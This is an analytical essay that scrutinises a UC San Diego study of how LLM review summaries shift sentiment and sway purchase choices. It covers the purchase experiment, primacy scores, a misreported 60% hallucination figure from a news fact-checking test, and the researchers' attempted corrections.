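The t value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If 4.5% is the model's estimate, a t of 4.406 implies a standard error of about one percentage point, and the true increase is probably between 2.5% and 6.5%. A 4.5% increase on a $40 headlamp is $1.80.

A small change in value can change many decisions when the options are close, which could explain why the same summaries moved choices by 31 points but prices by less than two dollars. Suppose that two kettles cost about the same and that the extra amount people would pay for one over the other follows a normal distribution. To move the first kettle's share from 52.3% to 83.7%, its value has to rise by 0.92 standard deviations. If this rise is 4.5% of the price, the standard deviation is about 5% of the price, or $2 for a $40 kettle.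 That is a believable spread for two similar kettles that people know only from a few paragraphs.

The same calculation is much less believable if participants answered a yes-or-no question. It would then depend on how much people differ in what they think a kettle is worth compared with its price, and they surely differ by more than a couple of dollars. The small price effect is therefore another reason to think that participants chose between two manufacturers.

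This argument assumes that the stated prices reflect how much people valued the products, which may not be true. People pricing a kettle are likely to think of what kettles usually cost, and a flattering summary can't do much to change that. They have no such reference point when choosing between two kettles. The 4.5% may therefore understate how much more attractive the summaries made the products.

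The way researchers ask for a price affects the answer too. *Accurate Quality Elicitation in a Multi-attribute Choice Setting* (Im, 2023) compared two price lists for consumer products. With one list, people compared a product with various amounts of money, and with the other, they received money and decided whether to spend it on the product. People switched from one option to the other at different points on the two lists, although the products were the same.

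The San Diego researchers probably used a simpler survey question. Their reply to rs8Y cites a handbook on contingent valuation, a method in which people say what they would pay for something without actually paying. The dollar amounts from such a question are not very reliable. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable, because participants presumably answered the same question in both.

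### From stated choices to real spending

Survey respondents don't have to pay for a headlamp they say they would buy, and people tend to overstate both their willingness to buy and the price they would pay. If the question was yes or no, the 52% is a sign of this, since shops don't sell to half of the people who read a lukewarm review. If the exaggeration is the same in both conditions, the gap is roughly right. But the exaggeration could be larger for the summaries, because a positive summary makes it easy to say yes in a survey, while a real buyer has more reason to check further.

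The participants also saw only one text per product, so they had almost nothing else to base their decision on. Real product pages have a star rating, photographs and usually many other reviews, any of which might contradict a slanted summary. The simpler design suits a test of whether framing can affect decisions at all, which rs8Y had asked for, but it probably makes the effect larger than it would be in real shopping.

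Alessa said in the university's release that "in a high-stakes setting, the impact could be much more extreme." She may well mean that the consequences would be worse, which is plausible for medical documents, but it doesn't follow that a bad summary would sway more people. The experiment did not vary the stakes, and someone about to spend a month's salary has a good reason to read the original reviews.

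Researchers can make choices more realistic by giving participants what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to select an e-book they would receive. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the chatbot and 22.4% of the time with the search engine. Afterward, they could keep the book or exchange it for a dollar, which gave them a small incentive to consider whether they wanted it.

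The result from Salvi and colleagues shows that text from an LLM can influence choices with something at stake, though their chatbots were promoting certain books, not summarizing reviews. They correctly describe the effect as nearly tripling the rate. Under the San Diego study's convention, the same result would be reported as "39% more likely".

Review summaries can also affect purchases differently from earlier steps in shopping. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month field experiment with review summaries on a car-selling platform in Asia, where the average vehicle costs about $62,000. Shoppers there view a product page and then consult a dealer before buying, and interest and purchase are separate stages in the experiment. A flattering summary could lead more people to consult a dealer without increasing sales, if they notice the car's problems during the consultation.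 The San Diego participants made a single decision right after reading, which is closer to clicking on a product than to paying for it.

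## Whether tone, missing facts or the choice of examples explains the gap

UC San Diego explains the purchase result in two steps: LLMs give summaries a positive framing, and the framing then affects what people buy. Written out with its conclusion, the argument is:

1. LLM summaries change the framing of reviews.
2. A change in framing changes what readers choose.
3. So LLM summaries bias buyers.

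About one review in five changed sentiment class when a model summarized it, mostly to neutral. The purchase experiment is also good evidence that a large change in a text can change people's choices. But the conclusion goes further than these results. The word "bias" implies that buyers reason badly, and "LLM summaries" implies summaries in general, although the participants read only a few, which the researchers had picked because the tone had changed.

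Alessa and colleagues first relied on earlier research to link framing to choice, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper and a 2024 study by Qiang Wei and colleagues on how message framing affects purchases of green products. Tversky and Kahneman's examples of framing are much narrower than a change from "negative" to "positive".

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read about the number of people each program would save, and another group of 155 read about the number who would die:

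| Description | Certain program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

Both groups chose between the same two programs, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Yet 72% chose the certain program when it was described in terms of lives saved, compared with 22% when it was described in terms of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

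Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. If $v$ is the subjective value of an outcome, then

$$v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(600) \quad\text{and}\quad v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}\,v(-600)$$

Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. (The full theory also lets people give probabilities more or less weight than they deserve.)

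This is a bias because the facts stay the same. In their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call the rule that people break here the principle of invariance, under which different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They apply it to descriptions that the person choosing would, on reflection, recognize as equivalent.

That suggests testing a review summary by showing it to shoppers alongside the review and asking whether the two give the same information about the product. Most people would accept that "200 live" and "400 die" are equivalent once someone pointed out the arithmetic, but few would say the same of a review that complains about a broken part and a summary that leaves it out.

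### Three summaries of one kettle

Suppose a customer writes: "It boils a litre in three minutes. The handle gets so hot that I need a towel. I bought three of these a year ago, and one has stopped working." A summary could make this sound better in several ways:

| What changes | Summary |
|---|---|
| Wording | It boils a litre in just three minutes. A towel takes care of the hot handle, and two of the customer's three kettles are still going strong after a year. |
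| Omission | It boils a litre in just three minutes. The customer bought three of them. |
| False statement | It boils a litre in just three minutes. The handle stays cool, and all three of the customer's kettles still work after a year. |

Only the change in wording is framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, because a careful reader of the reworded summary could still work out everything important in the review. The summary that omits facts is more misleading than the reworded one, although it contains nothing false. Its mention of buying three kettles even sounds like a recommendation.

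A shopper who buys after reading the summary with omissions may be reasoning well from what she has read. Suppose a kettle costs $42 and is worth $50 to her if it lasts but $20 if it fails within a year. After reading the original review, she might put the chance of failure at one in three. The kettle is then worth 2/3 × $50 + 1/3 × $20 = $40, so she doesn't buy it. After reading the summary, she has no reason to expect more than the usual failure rate for kettles, perhaps 5%. The kettle is then worth $48.50, so she buys it. If she expects summaries to mention serious complaints, she can also reasonably take their absence as good news.

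The shopper still ends up with a kettle she would have turned down, but she reasoned well, so "cognitive bias" is the wrong name for what happened to her. The distinction matters in practice because someone who knows about framing can try rephrasing "two of three still work" as "one of three broke", but nobody can correct for a complaint they have never seen.

A diagram in the first version of Alessa and colleagues' paper links filtered content to "exposure bias", reworded content to framing bias, and hallucinations to other biases, such as trusting a supposed authority. But their measurements don't distinguish between these. A summary can move from "negative" to "positive" because the summarizing model softened, dropped or contradicted the complaints, and GPT-4o-mini gives it the same label in each case. The researchers then chose summaries for the purchase experiment based on this kind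 of change.

Omission probably explains most of the gap. The Samsung tablet summary differs from the review mainly in what it leaves out. Its clearest rewording is a minor one, in which extra storage that "doesn't work half of the time" becomes "unreliable". In ScienceBlog's example, a headlamp summary calls the product bright, versatile and perfect for camping but leaves out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the customer's remark about taking off two stars. It is also hard to summarize a bad review positively while keeping all the complaints. Even the kettle summary, reworded to sound positive, still mentions a hot handle and implies that one kettle in three failed.

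The researchers may be able to check this with their existing data. They could count the complaints missing from each summary in the experiment and see whether summaries with more omissions had larger effects. If there were only about ten products, the answer would be rough.

### What the choice of examples does to the result

The purchase experiment measured the effect of a shift to positive when one occurs, so it can't show the effect of an average summary.

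Choosing summaries that had shifted to positive was a sensible way to find out whether such changes can affect decisions at all. Only about 4% of the preprint's review summaries shifted that way, so a random set of 20 would contain fewer than one on average. The researchers would have used their 70 participants to test almost entirely summaries that had changed little or had become less positive. The choice is a problem only when someone presents the result as the effect of LLM summaries in general.

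The choice of examples also affected the starting point. Because all the original reviews were neutral or negative, participants chose the product only 52% of the time after reading them, which left room for a large increase. If 85% of readers already chose a product after reading a glowing review, a summary of that review could not raise the share by 31 points.

The selection could also have made the effect look smaller than it is. Some apparent shifts are labelling errors, in which the summary is no more positive than the review. If any of these got into the experiment, the effect of a real shift would be larger than 31 points. But the researchers were looking for extreme cases, so they probably noticed most of these errors.

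### From the chosen examples to an average

To estimate the effect of summaries in general, one can divide them into groups and add up each group's contribution:

$$\text{average effect} = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of summaries in group $k$, and $d_k$ is how much those summaries raise or lower purchases compared with the original reviews. The experiment gives $d_k$ for only one group, the shifts to positive, which make up 3.9% of the preprint's review summaries. If $d_k$ is zero for every other group, the formula gives the earlier figure of just over 1 point: 0.039 × 31.4 = 1.2, or about one changed decision in 80.

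This is only an illustration, because it depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested.

The estimate assumes that every shift to positive has as much effect as the extreme ones in the experiment. More than half of the shifts in the preprint went from neutral to positive, and these may well have less effect than a complete reversal, so the assumption probably makes the estimate too high.

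It also assumes that summaries in the other groups don't affect purchases, which is unlikely. About 12% of the summaries moved toward the negative end, mostly from positive to neutral. If each of these lowered purchases by 10 points, they would cancel the effect. About 4% went from negative to neutral, which probably raises purchases somewhat. Another 80% stayed in the same class, but many of them may have lost a complaint or two. If summaries in this group raised purchases by 1.5 points on average, the total effect would double. The true average could therefore be several times larger than 1.2 points, or it could be negative.

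The shares come from older models and the 31 points come from hypothetical purchases, so the result could be quite different for a current chatbot and a shopper spending real money.

The effect is also less even than the average suggests, because only neutral and negative reviews can shift to positive. In the preprint, 5% to 33% of them did. Multiplying that share by 31.4 points gives, under the same assumptions, an average effect of 1.6 to 10 points for people considering a product that a customer disliked. These shoppers would also have benefited most from reading the complaints.

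### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

An LLM summary differs from the original review in more than its tone. It is shorter, usually better organized, and free of the digressions and spelling mistakes that make some customers sound unreliable. Any of these differences could make a product more appealing. A few more conditions in the experiment would have helped to separate them:

| Text | Compared with | What the comparison would isolate |
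|---|---|---|
| Faithful LLM summary | Original review | The effect of a shorter, smoother text |
| Faithful LLM summary | Slanted LLM summary | The effect of the slant |
| Positively worded LLM summary that keeps every complaint | Slanted LLM summary | How much of the effect comes from omission |
| Human summary | LLM summary of the same review | Whether LLMs distort reviews more than people do |
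| Human text as positive as the slanted summary | Slanted LLM summary | Any effect of LLM writing apart from its positive tone |

ScienceBlog reports that participants chose between a slanted text and one that had kept its original tone. If this is right, the experiment may have included something close to a faithful summary. If the second text was also an LLM summary, both texts had a similar length and style, so length and style could not explain why people preferred the slanted one. But the 52% figure comes from original reviews, so the published gap still compares a summary with a full review.

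Other researchers have included this kind of control. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment comparing politically biased models with an unbiased one. Participants who used a biased model were more likely to adopt its opinions, even when these went against their own party. Because the other participants also used an LLM, using one can't by itself explain the difference.

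Comparing the most distorted LLM summaries with ordinary human ones would be unfair. The researchers would have to use random summaries from both sources, or pick the most distorted from each in the same way.

The comparison with an equally positive human text could change the meaning of the finding the most. If people also chose the product 84% of the time after reading a favorable paragraph by a human, the experiment would have confirmed the unsurprising fact that people like products more after reading good things about them. The finding specific to LLMs would then be how often they produce such a paragraph from a lukewarm or bad review, and the evidence for that is the 4% figure.

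The experiment compared a summary with the whole original review, but without a summary many shoppers would look at the star rating and skim the first few comments, which can also give a wrong impression. A summary that is slanted compared with the full review could still leave a shopper better informed than a quick look at the page would.

### The dispute over editorial judgement

Reviewer rs8Y objected to calling these changes bias at all. The reviewer wrote that summarizing always involves deciding what to emphasize and how to present it, and that highlighting part of a text or slightly changing its tone "might actually represent reasonable editorial judgment". rs8Y also complained that the paper treated changes in sentiment, changes in emphasis and factual errors as the same kind of problem.

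Alessa and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen tasks in which editorial judgement "should not broadly apply". They argued that a summary of a review should preserve the customer's judgement without adding sentiment of the model's own. They also argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, and that a summary that relies too much on some of them risks taking statements out of context.

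The area chair found this "only partially convincing". The chair agreed that changing the sentiment of a review is "arguably always bad", but rejected the claim about interviews, arguing that if all parts of an interview were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization." The chair called this the most important remaining concern and said a convincing answer would make the paper much stronger. The purchase experiment could be part of that answer.

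The chair was right about interviews. They contain greetings, repetition and unproductive questions, and a summary that gave these equal space would be useless.

For reviews, the researchers have the stronger argument, though even here "always" goes too far. If a customer praises a kettle for three paragraphs and adds in the last line that it caught fire, a summary that preserved the overall tone would be mostly positive, while a useful one would start with the fire. The tablet review is a milder case, where a negative summary arguably serves other shoppers better than a neutral one. A summary should be judged by whether it tells shoppers what they need to know to decide, and a change of tone is only a rough sign that it doesn't.

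The summaries in the purchase experiment still fail this standard if ScienceBlog's headlamp example is typical, because no sensible editor would drop every complaint from a review whose writer had taken off two stars. The objection is stronger against the overall rate of framing changes, which also counts summaries that made a mildly positive review neutral by leaving out some enthusiastic remarks.

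rs8Y's complaint about missing human summarizers is closely related, because human summaries would show how much variation ordinary editorial judgement produces. The researchers' reply, that people can't summarize at this scale anyway, doesn't help to decide which changes are errors and which are reasonable choices that a careful person would also make. The area chair did not include a human comparison in the list of suggested revisions.

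The reviewer also asked how much change is too much, and whether a framing-change rate of 10% would be acceptable, compared with the paper's rate of about 21%. Alessa and colleagues agreed that more work is needed to find the threshold at which small differences become a problem, and described their study as a first look at tasks where such changes are undesirable.

The harm depends on how often summaries change the original text, how much each change affects decisions, and how serious a wrong decision would be, so no single percentage could settle the question. A 10% rate could be harmless if the changes are slight and the product is a $15 radio, but unacceptable if the summaries reverse the meaning of a patient's medical record. The purchase experiment measured only the effect of very large changes on choices between inexpensive products. To find a threshold, researchers would need to vary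 the size of the change and see when choices begin to shift. For example, they could give different groups summaries of the same review with one, two or all of its complaints removed.

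## Emphasis on a text's opening, and the 60% hallucination figure

A complaint's position in a review may affect whether a summary drops it. Alessa and colleagues had in mind reviews that open with praise and end with criticism when they devised a primacy score, which measures how often summaries favor the beginning of a text.

### How the primacy score works

The researchers used a model called multilingual-E5 to turn the summary and each third of the source into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The medium-sized version of E5 produces 768 numbers for each text.

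To compare two embeddings, one can picture each as an arrow and measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

The primacy score is the share of summaries that resemble the first third of the source more than the middle third by over 0.05:

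$$\psi_{\text{pri}} = \frac{\text{number of summaries with } s_b > s_m + 0.05}{n}$$

Here $s_b$ is the summary's similarity to the beginning, $s_m$ is its similarity to the middle, and $n$ is the number of summaries. A summary with similarities of 0.88 and 0.82 counts as biased, while one with 0.86 and 0.82 does not.

These are the scores for all six models, with the average similarities for reviews:

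| Model | Primacy score, reviews | Primacy score, interviews | Similarity to first third | Similarity to middle third | Similarity to last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.836 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 4.0% | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | 5.1% | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 13.0% | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
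| Gemma-3-27B | 23.7% | 17.6% | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.892 |

The twelve scores range from 4.0% to 23.7%, and their average is the published 10.12%. For reviews alone the average is 11.8%.

Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that the results for Qwen and Gemma were "consistent with our original findings". The direction is the same, but for reviews the two newer models scored about three times as high as the original four. Their summaries aren't necessarily worse. Gemma's summaries resembled the middle of a review (0.896) more closely than any original model's resembled the beginning (0.836 to 0.860). Perhaps Gemma writes longer summaries that cover more of the whole review, especially the opening. A shopper could well learn more about the middle of a review from Gemma's summary than from that of Phi-3-mini, which has the best score in the table.

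### Whether the opening tilts the summary

The study did not test whether an emphasis on the opening affects what people buy. The researchers picked the summaries for the purchase experiment because their sentiment had changed, not because they favored one part of the review. Live Science nevertheless presents this emphasis as one of two reasons participants bought more after reading summaries.

Emphasis on a review's opening could be one reason the summaries encourage people to buy. If a customer praises a kettle's speed and looks for two paragraphs, then reports at the end that the lid has snapped off, a summary of the opening would be too positive. But the same emphasis would make a summary too negative if the customer began by complaining angrily about a late delivery and went on to praise the product. The overall effect on shoppers depends on how customers tend to arrange their reviews,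 which the researchers did not examine.

The evidence the researchers did publish is mixed. The Samsung tablet review fits the pattern of praise first and complaints later, yet GPT-3.5-turbo's summary consists mostly of complaints and ends, like the review, with the customer returning the tablet. Differences between the models don't support a simple link either, since Phi-3-mini changed the sentiment of reviews most often but had the lowest primacy score for them. The researchers have both measures for every summary, so they could check the link directly. If the opening matters, summaries that favor it should shift to positive more often.

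Live Science also calls the emphasis on the beginning "lost in the middle". The name comes from earlier research in which models did better with information at the beginning or end of a long input than in between. In the San Diego data, the summaries emphasized the end of a text no more than the middle.

### Objections to the score

Reviewer HufX pointed out that the similarities for the beginning (0.828 to 0.860 in the first version, across reviews and interviews) overlap heavily with those for the middle (0.822 to 0.842), and asked whether the effect was real. The ranges overlap because they combine different models. Within each model, the average for the beginning is always higher than for the middle.

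To show this, Alessa and colleagues ran paired t-tests. A paired test takes the difference between the two similarities for each summary, then asks whether the average difference could plausibly be zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary), and $n$ is the number of summaries. The t values ranged from 18.3 to 28.3, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The researchers called the result significant for all models, although the table in their reply does not include GPT-3.5-turbo.

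A statistically significant difference can still be small, because $t$ grows with the number of summaries. For Llama-3-8B's reviews, the average difference is 0.018 and $t$ is 28.3, so with 1,000 summaries the standard deviation must be about 0.020. With only ten summaries and the same difference and spread, $t$ would be 2.8 and the p-value about 0.02. With 1,000, the p-value is around 10⁻¹³⁰, which is much stronger evidence that a difference exists, though the size of the difference is the same.

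The average difference of 0.018 is nearly as large as the standard deviation, so if the differences follow a bell curve, about four in five summaries lean at least slightly toward the opening. But nobody has shown what a difference of 0.018 looks like in an actual summary, or whether a reader would notice it. Some of this lean is probably harmless, since customers often name the product and explain why they bought it in the first few lines, and a good summary does the same.

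One of the t-tests also conflicts with the preprint. For Phi-3-mini's interviews, the preprint gives average similarities of 0.828 and 0.827, but the researchers reported a t value of 19.9. A difference of 0.001 could produce such a value only if it were almost the same in every summary, but 4.9% of these summaries had differences above 0.05, so one of the published numbers must be wrong.

HufX also called the threshold of 0.05 arbitrary. The researchers agreed that it was "a simple heuristic" and listed it as a limitation. With the same bell curve for Llama-3-8B, a threshold of 0.02 would give a primacy score of about 46%, and 0.07 would give about 0.5%. The published figure of roughly one summary in ten is therefore mainly useful for comparing models and is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

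The preprint's threshold of "at least 5%" refers to a gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity, which doesn't mean that the summary contains 5% more material from the beginning. According to Hugging Face's *Multilingual-E5-base*, the documentation for the medium-sized E5 model, similarities normally fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and their order matters more than their absolute values. A gap of 0.05 is about a sixth of that range.

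According to the same page, the model cuts off any text after 512 tokens. If the researchers' September statistics are right, the average review length was 2,180, or about 727 for each third. Unless the researchers used a version without this limit or worked around it, the comparison ignored about 30% of an average third if those lengths are in tokens, and more if they are in words.

Two reviewers asked why the score excludes the last third of the text. Alessa and colleagues answered that they had left it out deliberately, to keep primacy separate from recency bias, an excessive focus on the end. They did report the similarities for the last third. On average these are almost the same as for the middle, so including them would probably not change the overall result much.

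For individual reviews, though, the omission is awkward. A review might open with praise, give neutral details in the middle third and end with complaints. If a summary covers the praise and the details equally but drops every complaint, $s_b$ is close to $s_m$, so the score doesn't count it. The researchers used almost the same example to explain why primacy matters. The area chair advised them either to analyze recency as well or to focus on primacy and explain why, and the final abstract mentions only primacy.

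### The news test

For the news fact-checking test behind the 60% figure, Alessa and colleagues collected English-language political articles from nine outlets, including the BBC, Reuters and The New York Times, through NewsAPI, a service covering about 150,000 publishers. After removing duplicates, they had 2,801 short descriptions of news events. They collected these after April 2025, about six months after the latest date covered by any tested model's training data.

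Another model then negated each description. For example, "the Senate passed the bill" would become "the Senate did not pass the bill". The researchers checked the negations by hand. For comparison, they also tested the models on 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020, before all the cutoffs, again with negated versions.

The researchers told each model to act as a fact-checker, predict whether the event had occurred, and answer only "True" or "False". The models could not look anything up or answer "I don't know", which is the only honest answer to most questions about events after their training ended.

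The preprint has results for three small models:

| Model | True items called false, 2016–2020 news | True items called false, 2025 news | Negated items called true, 2025 news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 25% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 65% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini | 86% | 91% | 2% |
| Average | 54.7% | 60.3% | 29.3% |

The average of 25%, 65% and 91% is 60.33%, exactly the hallucination rate in the final abstract, so that rate is almost certainly the average share of true news items from 2025 that three small models labeled false. The preprint's abstract gives 57.33%, which doesn't fit its own table, so the later figure is probably a correction. Alessa and colleagues describe the final paper's results as averages "across all tested models", but this figure still matches the average for three models even though they had added Qwen and Gemma, so they apparently did not run the news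 test on those two.

Calling this hallucination stretches the word, which usually means that a model has invented something, such as a court case or a quotation. Here the researchers counted a model's wrong one-word answers to questions it had no way of answering.

The rate also leaves out the negated items, which make up half of the test. A model that always answered "False" would have a hallucination rate of 100% even though it got every negated item right, while one that always answered "True" would have a rate of 0% despite getting all of them wrong. Phi-3-mini answered "False" about 94% of the time and alone contributes half of the 60.33%. Llama-3-8B has the lowest rate largely because it answered "True" about two thirds of the time. Counting both true and negated items, the three models were wrong in 45% of cases, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

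The knowledge cutoff doesn't explain much of the error either. On news from 2016 to 2020, the same models labeled about 55% of true items false, only six points less than on the newer set. The older items could have been in the training data, but a small model won't have memorized most of the news articles it was trained on. The newer set also contains only political news, so even the six-point difference may not be due to the cutoff.

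### Strict accuracy

Alessa and colleagues used strict accuracy, a better measure for a model that favors one answer. It is the share of pairs in which the model both accepts the true item and rejects the negated one. A model that always answers "True" or always answers "False" scores zero.

Guessing by coin toss gives a strict accuracy of 25%, because the guess has a one in two chance of being right about each version and must be right about both. A guesser that favors one answer does worse, because answering "True" with probability $p$ gives a strict accuracy of $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half.

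On the 2025 news, Llama-3-8B scored 21%, Llama-3.2-3B 15% and Phi-3-mini 8%, all below the 25% from guessing. On the older news they scored 26%, 19% and 12%. It would be easy to conclude that the models knew less than a coin, but the published accuracies make it possible to work out what happened in each pair for the 2025 news:

| Model | Both right | "True" to both | "False" to both | Both wrong |
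|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The models gave the same answer to an item and its opposite in 75% to 91% of pairs. Their answers seem to have depended mostly on the item's subject, or on a bias toward one answer, and little on the word "not". When they answered the two versions differently, they were usually right. Llama-3-8B, for example, was right about both in 21% of pairs and wrong about both in 4%.

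This doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew anything about 2025. HufX noted that some political news is predictable, such as a president remaining in office during a known term, and the researchers accepted this as a limitation. News reports also tend to describe things that happened, so a sentence about something not happening may look false whatever its subject. Either way, the test shows these models are nearly useless as fact-checkers when they can't look anything up.

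### How the figure became a claim about products

UC San Diego wrote in its release that LLMs hallucinated 60% of the time "when answering user questions" outside their training data. No users asked questions in this test, but the university explained in the next sentence that the questions were about real and fake news items.

Live Science did not keep that distinction clear. Its article wrongly links the rate to questions about the products, elsewhere links it to questions about the reviews, and pairs the "alarming 60% hallucination rate" with the buying result in the headline. A few paragraphs earlier, the article describes the news test more or less correctly and quotes Alessa as saying that a model "may incorrectly state that an event never occurred" if it happened after training.

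The mistake could lead a reader of the article to think the study found that 60% of what a chatbot says about a headlamp is false and that people buy the headlamp anyway. The researchers never measured how many false statements the review summaries contained. Summarizing a review is also a very different task for a model from the news test. To summarize a review, the model has the whole text and doesn't need to know anything else about the product. In the news test, it had only the claim it was supposed to check.

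### Chatbots that can search the web

The leading chatbots now look up recent events, which none of the models in the news test could do. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reporting. Four got more than 90% right, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o-mini got 69%.

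Search accounted for most of the difference. On questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the chatbots scored between 89% and 97% with search and between 51% and 61% without it, when guessing would give 20%. These figures can't be compared directly with the San Diego results, because choosing among five answers is a different task from judging a single statement. But they show that a chatbot's performance without search is a poor guide to its performance with search.

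The multiple-choice format probably inflates the chatbots' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by about 16 points. Subtle errors in the questions, such as crediting a figure to the wrong organization, lowered accuracy much more. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on questions with such errors. These questions are closer to what the negated news items were meant to test, and they remained a serious weakness for the chatbots even with search.

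A chatbot that can search the web may also not do so. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center, discusses a test in which *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The first answer is the same kind of error that makes up the 60.33%, in which a model called a true report false when the news was too recent for its training data.

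## Attempts to correct slanted summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making the models more faithful, 15 for summaries and three for the news test. They tested these on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, and published the detailed results in the first version of the paper. When they added Qwen and Gemma, they gave the paper's reviewers only results without the corrections for those models. They didn't show shoppers any corrected summaries, so they measured how the corrections affected the texts but not buying decisions.

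### How the methods work

Some methods change only the prompt. The "self-awareness" prompt tells the model that it is an unbiased summarizer and should preserve the original sentiment, avoid framing bias and not omit the middle. Other prompts ask the model to describe the beginning, middle and end before summarizing, or to write a draft, look for bias in it and rewrite it.

Another group of methods changed the text that the model received. In one, the model summarized each third of a review separately, using about a third of the summary's total length for each, and the three results formed the final summary. In another, the researchers shuffled the review's sentences so that the model could not favor the opening because of its position.

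The remaining methods change how the model chooses words as it writes. An LLM produces text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3 and doubled the probability of keywords from the middle of the text.

Mirostat decoding instead tries to keep the writing equally unpredictable throughout. The surprise of a token with probability $p_t$ is $s_t = -\log p_t$, and after each token the method updates a running value:

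$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - 0.1\,(s_t - 2)$$

This value sets the temperature, $e^{\mu}$, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens. If the last token was more surprising than the target of 2, the temperature falls and the model favors likelier tokens for the next choice. The researchers hoped that this would stop the model from focusing too much on a review's first sentences. But the method never compares the summary with the review, so any improvement in coverage or tone would be indirect.

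### Nine fewer changes in 1,000 reviews

The researchers highlighted five methods in their results for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews:

| Method | Framing-change rate | Primacy score | Average similarity to the three thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 7.0% | 0.843 |
| Lower weights for negative words | 13.6% | 18.4% | 0.858 |
| Mirostat decoding | 13.8% | 15.5% | 0.902 |
| Separate summaries of each third | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0.910 |
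| Self-awareness prompt | 15.2% | 22.9% | 0.889 |
| Shuffled sentences | 21.2% | 11.5% | 0.891 |

The best method reduced framing changes from 145 to 136 per 1,000 reviews, or 0.9 percentage points. If these were two separate samples of 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so the reduction could easily be chance.

The model presumably summarized the same reviews both times, which allows a more sensitive comparison. McNemar's test ignores the reviews that had the same outcome with and without the correction:

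$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of reviews whose class changed only without the correction, and $c$ is the number whose class changed only with it. Since $b - c$ is 9, the statistic is 81 divided by $b + c$. It passes the 5% threshold of 3.84 only if $b + c$ is at most 21, for example if the correction fixed 15 summaries and spoiled six.

So few differences would be surprising, because the method altered many summaries, at least 114 of which crossed the primacy threshold. If 60 reviews had different framing outcomes, $\chi^2$ would be only 1.35. The method was also the best of 15, and if all 15 were ineffective, the best could easily show a drop of nine reviews by chance. Only three of the 15 lowered Llama-3-8B's rate for reviews at all.

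### What happens to a negative review

Lowering the weight of negative words is an odd way to keep a summary faithful. Suppose a model describing a kettle's lid gives "flimsy" a probability of 40% and "light" 15%. The correction cuts "flimsy" to 12%, making "light" the more likely word. At the study's settings, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, so a negative word is kept only if it was more than 3.3 times as likely as the most likely ordinary alternative.

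The correction can help when a model makes a positive review sound too negative. Without it, Llama-3-8B moved 8.0% of reviews toward the negative end and 6.5% toward the positive end, so there was room for improvement. But the correction also applies to negative reviews, whose summaries need the words it discourages to convey the customer's complaints.

The framing-change rate can fall even when this damage occurs. If the method kept 40 positive reviews from becoming neutral but turned 31 negative ones neutral or positive, the number of framing changes would still fall by nine. Shoppers would then see more of the flattering summaries that raised purchases in the San Diego experiment. The researchers did not break down the corrected results by direction, so outsiders cannot rule this out. On interviews, the same method raised the framing-change rate for all three models, in the worst case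 from 22.1% to 29.6%.

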